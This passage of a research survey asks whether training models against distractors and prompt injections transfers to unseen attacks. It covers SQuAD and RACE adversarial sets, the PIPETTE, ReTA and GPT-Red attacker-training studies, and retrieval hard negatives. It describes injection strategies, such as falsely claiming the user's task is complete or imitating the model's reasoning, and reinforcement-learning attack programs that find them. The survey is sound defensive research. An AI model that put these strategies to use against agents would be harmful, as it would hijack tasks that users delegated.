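Training raised the model's score by 35.6 points on AddSent but by only 4.9 on AddSentMod, so 14% of the gain carried over. Both tests build their distractors by the same recipe, so most of the protection was lost at about level 2 (changed wording or position). Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. But it can't have ignored every last sentence, because some ordinary paragraphs have their answer there and the score on those paragraphs hardly fell. It had probably learned to ignore last sentences that looked like AddSent's distractors.

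AddSentMod changes two things. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) tested them separately, using a stronger model. They also wrote a more varied generator, AddSentDiverse, which inserts each distractor at a random position and draws the fake answer from all answers of the same type in the training data. These are their F1 scores.

| Training data | Ordinary paragraphs | AddSent (distractor at end) | Distractor at front | Distractor at random place | AddSentMod (front, new fake answers) |
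|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor to the front lowered the score of the model trained with AddSent by 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5, so position was the main cue. About 13% of the gain from training remained after both changes, almost the same share as in 2017. The model trained with AddSentDiverse kept the whole gain, but its score on ordinary paragraphs fell by about one point.

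Training with the distractor always at the front produced the opposite weakness, with a score of 79.8 when the test distractor was at the front and 60.2 when it was at the end. Wang and Bansal could even predict such failures from placement alone. For sentence *a* in a paragraph of *n* sentences, they calculated how strongly training would mark that place as suspicious:

suspicion(*a*) = P(*X* = *a*) + P(*Y* = *n* − *a*)

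*X* is the distractor's position in the training paragraphs counted from the front, and *Y* is its position counted from the back. When the training distractor was always the third sentence, the formula predicts slightly better protection against distractors at the end than at the front, and the measured scores were 75.5 and 72.8. When it was always the sixth, the formula predicts a much larger difference, and the scores were 77.7 and 64.4. A model that judged only relevance would not show these differences.

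Test designers have since adopted random placement, as in GSM-DC. *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of distraction by images, places the relevant picture at random among the others. When a question refers to boxes drawn on the relevant picture, the distractor pictures have matching boxes.

### Other cues remain

AddSentDiverse removed two cues, but its distractors, like those in every test, were still near-copies of the question. A model could have done well by ignoring any sentence that closely resembled the question.

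Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, found evidence of this kind of rule. They used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice reading questions from school exams. Their version of AddSent inserts two altered copies of the question at random places, each joined to one of the wrong options, so neither the position nor the list of fake answers is fixed.

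They also tried three other attacks. One misspells important words, one replaces the wrong options with phrases from the passage, and one replaces them with options generated by a language model. They trained on each attack separately and on a mixture of all four. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack used in training | Tested on original questions | Tested on AddSent | Tested on misspelling | Tested on extracted options | Tested on generated options |
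|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 48.8 | 68.9 |
| AddSent | 82.1 | 88.0 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 66.6 |
| Misspelling | 81.5 | 57.8 | 74.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 |
| Extracted options | 80.0 | 76.2 | 66.4 | 89.4 | 73.3 |
| Generated options | 81.1 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 86.5 |
| Mixture of all four | 81.0 | 88.0 | 75.4 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

Training on one attack mainly helped against that attack. When the training and test attacks differed, accuracy fell in eight of the twelve combinations. The gains came between attacks that have something in common. Training on extracted options raised accuracy on AddSent by 14 points, just over half the gain from training on AddSent itself. Si and colleagues suggest that this training made the model rely less on matching words between the passage and the options, which is a small piece of evidence for a more general skill.

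Training on the mixture helped against all four attacks, but the mixture included all four, so the result doesn't show that the protection transfers to a new attack. After mixed training, the model also did better on AddSent questions (88.0%) than on the original questions (81.0%). AddSent only adds misleading text, so the added text must be revealing something about the answer.

To test what the models had learned, Si and colleagues inserted a copy of the question followed by the correct answer. This should make the question easier, and the model with no attack training scored 95.8%. The model trained on AddSent scored 19.7% and the one trained on the mixture scored 11.3%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. These models had apparently learned to reject any option that appears next to a copy of the question, even when it is correct. Models that discard the last real sentence make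 the same error, but their cue is position rather than resemblance to the question.

The new answer options also contained cues that helped a model identify the right answer. When the researchers trained a model on the options alone, with no passage or question, it picked the right answer 39.8% of the time on the original data, 73.8% with extracted wrong options and 83.7% with generated ones.

### A parallel from image recognition

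Image researchers have compared artificial and natural changes across far more models, including 204 in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The paper defines robustness as how much better a model does on changed images than its ordinary accuracy would predict, because better models tend to do better on every test. Robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. One exception was that models trained against tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes coped better than expected with small differences between video frames, but they were often less accurate overall.

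The choice of corruptions matters too. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions into six categories and built tests with three from each. Robustness on these tests correlated with robustness on five natural image sets at 0.748 on average, compared with 0.702 and 0.650 for two established tests. Both established tests predicted robustness better on two of the five sets, though only narrowly on one. These figures are not comparable with the 0.24, because Laugros and colleagues measured robustness as the plain drop in accuracy. They also measure how well tests predict natural robustness, and corruptions that make a good test may not make good training data.

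### Does pretraining favour relevance?

The weakest premise is that nothing favours the relevance rule. Even if the fine-tuning examples are neutral, pretraining may already have biased the model towards that rule.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested for such a preference in grammar. The researchers fine-tuned models to sort sentences into two classes, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and every sentence in the second class had neither. The researchers then tested the models on sentences with only one of the two features.

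Models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface rule, even though separate tests showed that most of them could recognise the grammatical feature. RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, often followed the grammatical rule, though far from always. Pretraining can therefore teach a model to prefer the grammatical rule, but the models learned to recognise the feature long before they learned to prefer the rule based on it. The preference also depended on the surface cue. Most models ignored sentence length, for example, but relied heavily on capital letters.

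A few counterexamples made a large difference. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1% to 1% of the training examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. The model pretrained on a billion words switched to that rule when somewhere between 0.1% and 0.3% of examples were replaced, while those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, similarly found that on other language tasks, pretrained models resisted false cues because they generalised from a few counterexamples. Where these were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

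This may explain why RoBERTa failed in Si and colleagues' experiments. RACE passages don't usually contain the answer word for word, so the training data had few, if any, cases where a near-copy of the question appeared next to the right answer.

Current models have read far more than 30 billion words, so they may have a stronger preference for relevance. But relevance is harder to judge than a verb ending, and fine-tuning can still teach them to rely on surface cues. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers selected restaurant reviews so that only the positive ones mentioned ambiance, and the model learned to predict a positive review whenever the word appeared. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models trained to resist prompt injections rely on similar cues, including position.

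More pretraining does not guarantee a better preference either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch suddenly between shallow and generalising behaviour throughout pretraining. For *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models that differed only in their random starting weights and data order. The models learned about city positions from statements about distances and other geometric relations.

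The researchers then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles among four cities, which were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Median accuracy was 89% on new questions of this kind, but accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% on questions that mixed the two groups. The models that failed on mixed questions had fitted the training task as well as the others. When the researchers supplied the cities' true coordinates throughout training, accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. At least in this small artificial world, what the model already represented largely determined how far fine-tuning generalised.

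Researchers could therefore check for a preference by looking for a relevance signal before distractor training begins. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) supports this approach. It found in 11 models that fine-tuning generalised better when a linear probe could already read the relevant knowledge from the model.

Hong and colleagues found a possible signal of this kind. They compared a model's internal representation of each sentence in a medical case with its representation of the rest of the case. On questions where the distractor had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the distractor was the worst-fitting sentence 78–93% of the time, compared with roughly one in eight by chance, since a case has about eight sentences. The information was evidently in the models' representations, but the models did not use it. In the parrot example, Llama 3.1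 8B called the parrot a red herring in its written reasoning but still chose the teardrop cells.

However, a hard negative can fit the case very well without being relevant. These distractors were also synthetic, so the representations may partly reflect how generated sentences differ from the rest of a case, and the two-rules problem applies to the signal as well.

A more decisive test would fine-tune a current model on distractors that all carry a known mark, then check whether it ignores unmarked distractors and still uses necessary evidence that carries the mark. If it did both without seeing any counterexamples during fine-tuning, it would have learned to judge relevance in its earlier training. If it needed counterexamples, the number required would show how strongly it initially favored the mark over relevance.

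## The case that transfer depends on the variety of the training examples

Models trained on AddSent lost most of their protection when the distractor changed position, while those trained on AddSentDiverse, which varied the position and the fake answers, kept it. On the third view, protection from distractor training in general likewise depends on how many different ways of misleading the model the training set covers, not on how many examples it contains.

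If every injection in the training set claims that the user's task is already finished, a model can resist them all by learning to ignore that claim, without learning whose instructions to follow. Each added attack strategy makes this kind of shortcut more complicated but leaves the rule "do only what the user asked" just as simple. With enough strategies in the training set, the general rule should become easier to learn than the shortcut.

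That last step is uncertain, because a model might instead learn a separate defence for each strategy. This would protect it against new wordings of familiar strategies but not against an unfamiliar one. In either case, varied examples would help more than a larger number of similar ones, so an experiment can support this view without showing that the model has learned a general defence.

### More attacks, weaker protection

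Developers often harden an agent by using an automated attacker to find injections that work, then training the agent on them. In the PIPETTE study of November 2026, He and colleagues used two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to test whether a more successful attacker provides better training data.

PISmith and RL-Hammer both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The attack model writes a group of candidates for one task, and the program inserts each into the agent's tool output. Training makes the attack model more likely to write candidates like those that succeeded. The researchers ran both programs on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker's task, and kept every injection that worked. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

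The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on each set separately, then did the same with Llama 3.1 8B and the injections found against it. They tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo cases, using three attacks that were not in the training sets. ChatInject is static and imitates the markers between messages. TAP and Genetic are adaptive and use a small language model to keep rewriting the injection. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates, in per cent. The last column is for a third attack program, which the researchers designed to find more varied attacks.

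| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

PISmith's larger sets of attacks led to weaker protection in three of the four settings. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that the largest gap, 47.5% for PISmith against 27.5%, is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. That gap is just short of conventional significance in a simple two-sample test (z ≈ 1.85). The other three gaps are only one or two tasks each, and one favours PISmith. The results are therefore good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee better protection,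 but weak evidence that they make it worse.

The researchers chose the 40 cases because static attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't measure the rate an ordinary user would face.

Differences in benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes, also complicate the comparison. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks before any training, 60.8% after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, and 54.6% after reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's. Some of RL-Hammer's advantage may therefore come from the agent doing less of everything. Llama's benign utility fell further after supervised fine-tuning, from 40.2% to about 16% with either set of attacks.

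The training method mattered at least as much as the data. With PISmith's attacks, Qwen3-4B had a worst-case attack success rate of 47.5% after reinforcement learning and 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned version completed fewer ordinary tasks (53.6%).

### Why attack programs repeat themselves

He et al. attribute the small benefit of PISmith's extra attacks partly to mode collapse, in which a model trained for reward settles on a narrow range of outputs. An attack model gets the same reward for reusing a strategy as for finding a new one, and reusing one is less risky.

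Both programs have features meant to prevent this. PISmith gives a bonus for less predictable text but reduces the bonus once attacks start to succeed. RL-Hammer's researchers tried rewarding injections that shared few word sequences with one another, or whose embeddings were far apart. They reported that the attack model earned these rewards by changing capitalization and wording, or by adding irrelevant text at the start, while keeping the same strategy.

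Ordinary diversity measures can overstate how varied a set of prompt injections is, because they compare whole texts. Much of an injection is detail about the attacker's task, such as an email address or an account number. An injection about a bank transfer and one about a calendar entry may share hardly any words, yet both may rely on the claim that the user's task is finished. These measures would rate the two as very different, although an agent could resist both in the same way.

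The variety of attacks can collapse severely enough to show up even in embedding distances. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three training runs in which the average embedding distance between attacks written for the same goal fell from about 0.23 to 0.14. All three runs used the same 25 goals, so the result may not hold for other goals.

### Sorting injections by strategy

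To measure variety in strategy, He and colleagues needed to remove the task details and compare what was left. They adapted a method from research on jailbreaks:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and writes a short explanation of how it redirects the agent, without mentioning the attacker's particular task. An injection that combines several strategies gets several explanations.
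2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector.
3. An algorithm looks for a small set of vectors, the dictionary, from which it can approximately rebuild all the explanations. The study used 32 dictionary vectors.
4. For each dictionary vector, the method finds the explanations that contribute most to it, and a language model uses them to write a name and description. The method then merges near-duplicates.

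The third step is sparse dictionary learning. It chooses the dictionary *D* and the weights Γ to minimise

½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

where the columns of *X* are the explanation vectors. The first term measures how badly the dictionary rebuilds them. The second adds up the sizes of all the weights, so it penalises using many dictionary vectors for one explanation. As a result, explanations that describe the same strategy in different words tend to share a dictionary vector, and an injection that mixes two strategies can draw on two. One entry in the resulting dictionary covers injections that announce the current task is complete and then reset the agent's instructions. Another covers those that present the attacker's task as an item already on the agent's to-do list.

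To score a new injection, the method rebuilds the injection's explanation from dictionary entries and selects the five entries with the largest weights. A language model then grades from 1 to 5 how fully those entries account for how the injection works. The explainability score (ES) is this grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reworded version of a known attack should score near 1, and an attack with a new strategy should score near 0.

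The researchers used this score to check for collapse. Every 25 training steps, they built a dictionary from all the successful attacks so far and measured how well it explained ChatInject's injections. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the first two dictionaries, even though the program was still collecting successful attacks.

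PIPETTE's attack program turns the same score into a reward:

coverage reward = success × (1 − ES)

Here success is 1 or 0. In an invented example, a successful injection with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1 for coverage, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed injection earns nothing, so the attack model can't earn this reward by writing gibberish. Every 25 steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary. It adds successful strategies that the old dictionary explained poorly and keeps all the earlier ones. With a fixed dictionary, the attack model could find one new strategy and keep collecting the reward for it indefinitely. If the program dropped older entries, the attack model could return to those strategies later and be rewarded for them again.

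### What the extra coverage achieved

With this reward, the score on ChatInject rose to about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. In all four settings of the table, training on the resulting attacks gave the lowest worst-case rate and higher benign utility than training on RL-Hammer's attacks. Benign utility for Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning was 59.8%, close to the untrained model's 61.9%, so this agent had not become safer by giving up on tasks.

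This is the study's best evidence for the third view, but variety was not the only difference. PIPETTE's set for Qwen3-4B was also the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections, and its program succeeded on the most training tasks (70.5%). Size alone is unlikely to explain the gain, given the PISmith result. But the attacks could still differ in strength or in how they were spread over the tasks, and He and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that low coverage is the only cause.

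The full PIPETTE method also changes how the agent trains. The agent learns to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's task. It also gets feedback on individual tokens as well as on the whole run, which is possible because the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. For each token *y* that the agent writes, the method calculates

log [ P(*y* | context, note to ignore the injection) ÷ P(*y* | context, note to follow it) ]

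A positive value means that the token was more likely when a note told the agent to ignore the injection, so training reinforces it.

The table shows the full method's results on three models. The attack columns give success rates on the 40 hard cases, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | TAP, before | TAP, after | Genetic, before | Genetic, after | Benign utility, before | Benign utility, after |
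|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0 | 2.5 | 70.0 | 5.0 | 93.8 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0 | 5.0 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 50.5 | 49.5 |

Performance on ordinary tasks fell very little. Under attack, however, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task less often than before. Its completion rate fell from 97.5% to 87.5% with TAP and to 90% with Genetic. SecOPD, an earlier training-based defence for the same model, kept this rate above 92% but let through 15% of TAP's attacks and 30% of Genetic's.

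A breakdown for Qwen3-4B suggests that most of the protection came from the varied attacks and a plain success-or-failure reward. Together they cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6% on a larger set of 420 cases. Adding the checks and the token feedback lowered it only slightly more, to 1.4%, but raised utility under attack from 45.5% to 58.1% and benign utility from 59.8% to 65.0%.

These agents were not trained on AgentDojo's tasks, although the two benchmarks share some tools and some kinds of attacker task, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The adaptive attackers were fairly weak because they used a 4-billion-parameter model to write injections. A stronger attacker or a larger budget might well succeed more often.

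### A training set clustered on two templates

The same four researchers found that narrow training seems to have made a model more vulnerable to an unseen family of attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, describe a pilot experiment for ReTA, a defence that also trains agents to reason about the user's task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a set of static attacks plus injections generated by RL-Hammer. The generated injections clustered on two templates. After training, the success rate of the unseen family, InjecAgent, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

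The average attack success rate still fell from 33.3% to 19.6% across five families of static attack that the researchers treated as unseen. But two of those families are the templates on which the generated attacks had clustered, which may explain some of the improvement. Genetic search succeeded in 40% of cases, down from 57.5%, and benign utility dropped from 61.9% to 49.5%. The protection was uneven, which is consistent with a model that had learned particular patterns. The pilot had no equally large, more varied training set for comparison, so it can't show that variety would have prevented the rise.

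Another experiment in the ReTA study comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers ran RL-Hammer with and without a reward for new strategies, divided each run into five phases of 50 steps, and trained a new agent on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, the attacks became more like known strategies over the run, and ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% against the agent trained on the first phase to 25% against the agent trained on the last. With the reward, the attacks became less like known strategies, and the success rate fell from 50% to 20%.

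The two trends move in the direction the third view predicts, but the levels support it less strongly. The last agent trained with the diversity reward did no better than the first agent trained without it. The 50% starting point is also odd, because the attacks in the two first phases scored almost the same for resemblance to known strategies (0.78 and 0.80). Something other than this measure of variety must explain most of that 30-point difference.

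### Evidence from jailbreaks and other attacks

Comparing training sets of equal size would separate the effect of variety from that of volume, and one such comparison exists for jailbreaks. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), the source of the dictionary method that PIPETTE and ReTA adapted, Dabas and colleagues broke jailbreak prompts down into skills and found that later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine skills from earlier ones. According to *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of automated attacks, Dabas and colleagues also found that robustness to unseen jailbreaks improved as the training set covered more skills, with the number of examples held fixed.

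If new attacks are mostly recombinations of known components, a model may not need a general rule to resist them. A separate defence for each common component would stop most of them, and only the few attacks with a new component would remain dangerous. The result may not fully apply to prompt injection, where refusing is not enough.

Two other studies show how far protection extends when training covers only some kinds of attack. *TRACER* (2026) trained models against several families of injection and tested them on the same families with new templates and paraphrases. The improvement carried over to the new wording, but the paper claims robustness only to known attacks or attacks from matching families. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score texts, for instance by how well a document answers a query. Training them to resist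 small changes to words or tokens did not reliably protect them against inserted content, and training against inserted content usually helped less with the other attacks.

Most of this evidence is consistent with models learning a separate defence for each kind of attack. The exception is reward models, which rate other models' answers during training. Training them on inserted content also protected them fairly well against changed words, so some transfer between kinds of attack is possible.

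### GPT-Red and a population of defenders

OpenAI has applied the idea on a far larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attack model that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. They argue that fixed collections of attacks are too small, so models overfit to the patterns in them. GPT-Red instead learns by self-play, in which attacker and defenders train against each other:

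1. The program picks a task, a defender model, a goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result or one email.
2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it. It then submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider could not reach.
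4. The defender continues its task with the injection in place. The attacker earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled into a narrow class of strategies, even though it had to find a new strategy each time the defender learned to resist one. Wallace and colleagues found that adding many defenders, each robust to different attacks, discouraged this because no single strategy worked on all of them. In one run, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks found against each defender on the other eight. These attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker was adjusting its strategy to each defender.

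OpenAI also varied the tasks by converting its existing training tasks into attack scenarios, including ones that involved web browsing, email and calendars, calls to arbitrary software functions, coding and screenshots. The attacker could place its text in a web page, a file, a function's output or an image.

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, and had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each main model since GPT-5.2. To test transfer, the researchers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of use and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89% in the best case. Some of the failures may be grading errors, but the lower scores suggest that many attacks still succeed.

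Other tests gave better results. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, fewer than 4% succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every injection that human contestants had written for that competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. Those injections were static and written against other models, so this is level 3 (another generator or task). GPT-Red's new attacks are level 5 (an attacker who adapts), though GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and may have learned their patterns.

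GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The test attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had trained to specialise in this strategy, which GPT-Red also uses. The result therefore shows how well training can fix a known weakness, but it gives little evidence about strategies missing from the training set.

These results also don't isolate the effect of variety. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in its general ability, the strength and number of attacks in its training, and the range of tasks. Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with training against fixed attackers, and self-play produced the most robust defenders. But an attacker that keeps learning produces stronger attacks as well as more varied ones. They conclude that robustness improves when attacker search, self-play training and the range of environments all grow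 together.

### Can variety be measured in advance?

The third view, that transfer depends on variety, can be tested only if researchers can judge how varied the examples are without looking at whether the training worked. Otherwise, whenever training failed to protect a model, they could reply that the examples had not been varied enough. The most natural definition of "the same strategy" has this problem, because it counts two attacks as the same if training on one protects against the other. It would then be true by definition that protection depends on covering many strategies.

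PIPETTE partly avoids this circularity. It calculates the coverage score from the attacks alone, before training any defender on them, so the score could have failed to predict which defender would be strongest. But it measures coverage by how well the dictionary explains ChatInject's injections, and ChatInject is one of the three attacks in the final test. The score therefore comes close to measuring whether the training set already contained the test's strategies. Language models also wrote the explanations and graded the matches, and nobody has checked the grades against human judgement.

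A fixed list of strategies, drawn up independently of any training results, would be a better yardstick. *SoK* (2026) proposes one called PIAtlas, which sorts injections only by how their text is constructed. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 131 finer divisions. One class covers text that misrepresents its source, and another covers appeals to authority, urgency or emotion.

Damianakis and Psounis used this list to compare attack programs on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. A language model labelled the techniques in each successful injection, with the name of the program that wrote it withheld. One program, Climbing the Hill, succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the researchers' own coverage-seeking program, AutoPI. But its successes used 21 of the 34 techniques, compared with AutoPI's 31, and more than 99% of them included a claim of authority. In equal samples of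 98 successes, Climbing the Hill used an average of 16.5 techniques and AutoPI used 22.9. So one attack program can succeed much more often than another while using less varied attacks, even when variety is defined independently of how a defender later performs.

This shows that variety can be measured, but not that training on varied attacks protects a model. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on any of these attacks. They leave that comparison to future work, which would need training sets of equal size and similar strength that cover different numbers of techniques. Leaving one class of attacks out of every set would also show whether variety teaches a model a general rule or only a longer list of separate defences.

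Even a fixed list may group attacks wrongly. People drew up PIAtlas's categories, and the techniques that look alike to people may not be the ones a model responds to in the same way. For example, Si and colleagues' extracted options look quite unlike AddSent, so a count of techniques would treat the two as unrelated, yet training on the extracted options gave considerable protection against AddSent.

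## Does the training help with real, cluttered search results?

Many systems look up text for a language model before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A developer first splits a collection such as Wikipedia into short passages. A retriever then scores the passages for relevance to each question and puts the best few, often five, into the model's context. Older retrievers such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the question. Dense retrievers turn the question and the passages into vectors and pick the passages with vectors closest to the question's. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each top passage and then reorders the passages.

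### Why a retriever's mistakes resemble the answer

A retriever selects passages that resemble the question, so the wrong passages it returns usually look like evidence. A better retriever finds the right passage more often, but the wrong ones it still returns are harder to tell from the right one.

In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested three models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. They gave each model one passage containing the answer and a growing number of wrong passages. Wrong passages from e5, the strongest retriever they tested, did more harm than those from BM25 or those chosen at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well, but not retrieved ones. In a separate test on ordinary search results, adding more of e5's passages raised accuracy at first, then lowered it or left it flat.

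Newer models still show some of this effect. For *MUDDLE* (2026), Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues took 270 questions about long documents and surrounded each source document with others of similar length. GPT-5 mini answered 76.3% correctly from the source alone, 74.8% with four unrelated documents added, and 70.7% with four on the same topic. The other two models tested showed no consistent difference in accuracy between related and unrelated documents.

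Unhelpful passages also differ in what a model must do to reject them. *RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of which album features Pink Floyd's song "Time". A model can reject a random passage, such as one about farming in Paraguay, by its subject alone. A general history of Pink Floyd is on topic, so the model must detect that it doesn't name the album.

Some hard negatives also contain a tempting wrong answer even though everything in them is true. For example, one question is about when *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005, but a retrieved passage gives September 2007 as the date a newer dub began on the same channel.

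A model can't reject a false statement by judging relevance. A page that wrongly puts "Time" on the album *Wish You Were Here*, for example, is entirely relevant. To catch the error, the model has to compare the page with other passages or with what it learned in training.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

The *One Piece* passage comes from Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, which puts a number on how much a passage misleads a model. The researchers give the model a question *q* and one passage *p* that doesn't contain the answer. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect is the probability that the model does anything else:

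DE_q(*p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

A score of 0 means the model is certain to abstain, and a score of 1 means it is certain to answer. Calculating the score takes little compute because it needs only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE". The *One Piece* passage scored 1 on all seven models in the study.

A passage can score high without misleading the model. The model may be answering from memory, or it may be bad at following the instruction to abstain, as the small Falcon-3-3B often was. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score only to rank passages for the same question.

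The score also predicts errors when the right passage is present. With only the right passage, Llama 3.3 70B answered 81.1% of a set of Natural Questions correctly. Adding a passage that scored below 0.2 lowered this to 80.1%, and adding one above 0.8 lowered it to 75.2%. Across the seven models, highly distracting passages lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. The models' scores correlated strongly with one another, so passages chosen with one model would probably distract another.

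### Training on the most distracting passages

To build a difficult training set, Amiraz and colleagues looked for distracting passages in three ways. They took the highest-ranked wrong passages from an ordinary search, with and without a reranker. They also changed the search itself by subtracting the answer's vector from the question's:

search vector = vector(question) − λ × vector(answer)

This favours passages that are close to the question but far from its answer. Setting λ to 1 worked best, since larger values returned off-topic passages and smaller ones returned nearly the same passages as an ordinary search. Finally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote passages of four kinds: a related topic, a hypothetical case with a different answer, a wrong answer that the text denies, and a wrong answer presented as uncertain. The researchers discarded any passage that contained the answer or that a checking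 model judged to imply it.

Ordinary search with a reranker supplied the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but for about 48% of questions another method supplied it. The "hard" set therefore mixes natural and synthetic distractors.

The researchers then trained two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. They compared the hard set with sets made from plain and reranked search results. Training on the hard set improved accuracy by up to 7.5% over training on search results. The largest difference in the detailed results is on WebQuestions, where Llama 3.2 3B scored 49.7% after training on the hard set and 42.1% after training on plain search results.

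These overall scores combine three kinds of test passage, and the researchers chose the passages of one kind the same way they chose those in the hard training set. The table gives accuracy in per cent on plain search results only.

| Questions | 3B, no training | 3B, search results | 3B, hard set | 8B, no training | 8B, search results | 8B, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.2 | 50.4 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.9 | 51.8 |
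| PopQA | 41.8 | 47.4 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 54.1 | 52.4 |
| TriviaQA | 77.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| WebQuestions | 44.7 | 45.7 | 49.6 | 43.2 | 51.1 | 50.7 |

Hard training beat no training in seven of the eight comparisons, which is evidence of transfer at level 4 (naturally collected clutter). But training on plain search results beat hard training in six of the eight. Hard training was ahead mostly on the hard test passages, which are at level 1 (new items from the same generator), and it led there by 4 to 12 points on the first three question sets. A developer whose users mostly see ordinary search results may therefore gain little from the extra effort, although hard training does protect against the occasional very misleading passage.

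Half of the examples in the hard set had no passage with the answer, so the model had to answer from memory. The published accuracies imply that this was true of only about a fifth of the Natural Questions with plain search results, and probably of a similar share of the training set made from such results. When no passage had the answer, Llama 3.1 8B got 32.0% of Natural Questions right after hard training, compared with 21.0% after training on plain results. When a passage did have the answer, hard training led to lower accuracy (59.8% against 62.4%). Some of the gain may therefore come from the model answering from memory more often, not from judging passages better.

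### Random noise or real search results?

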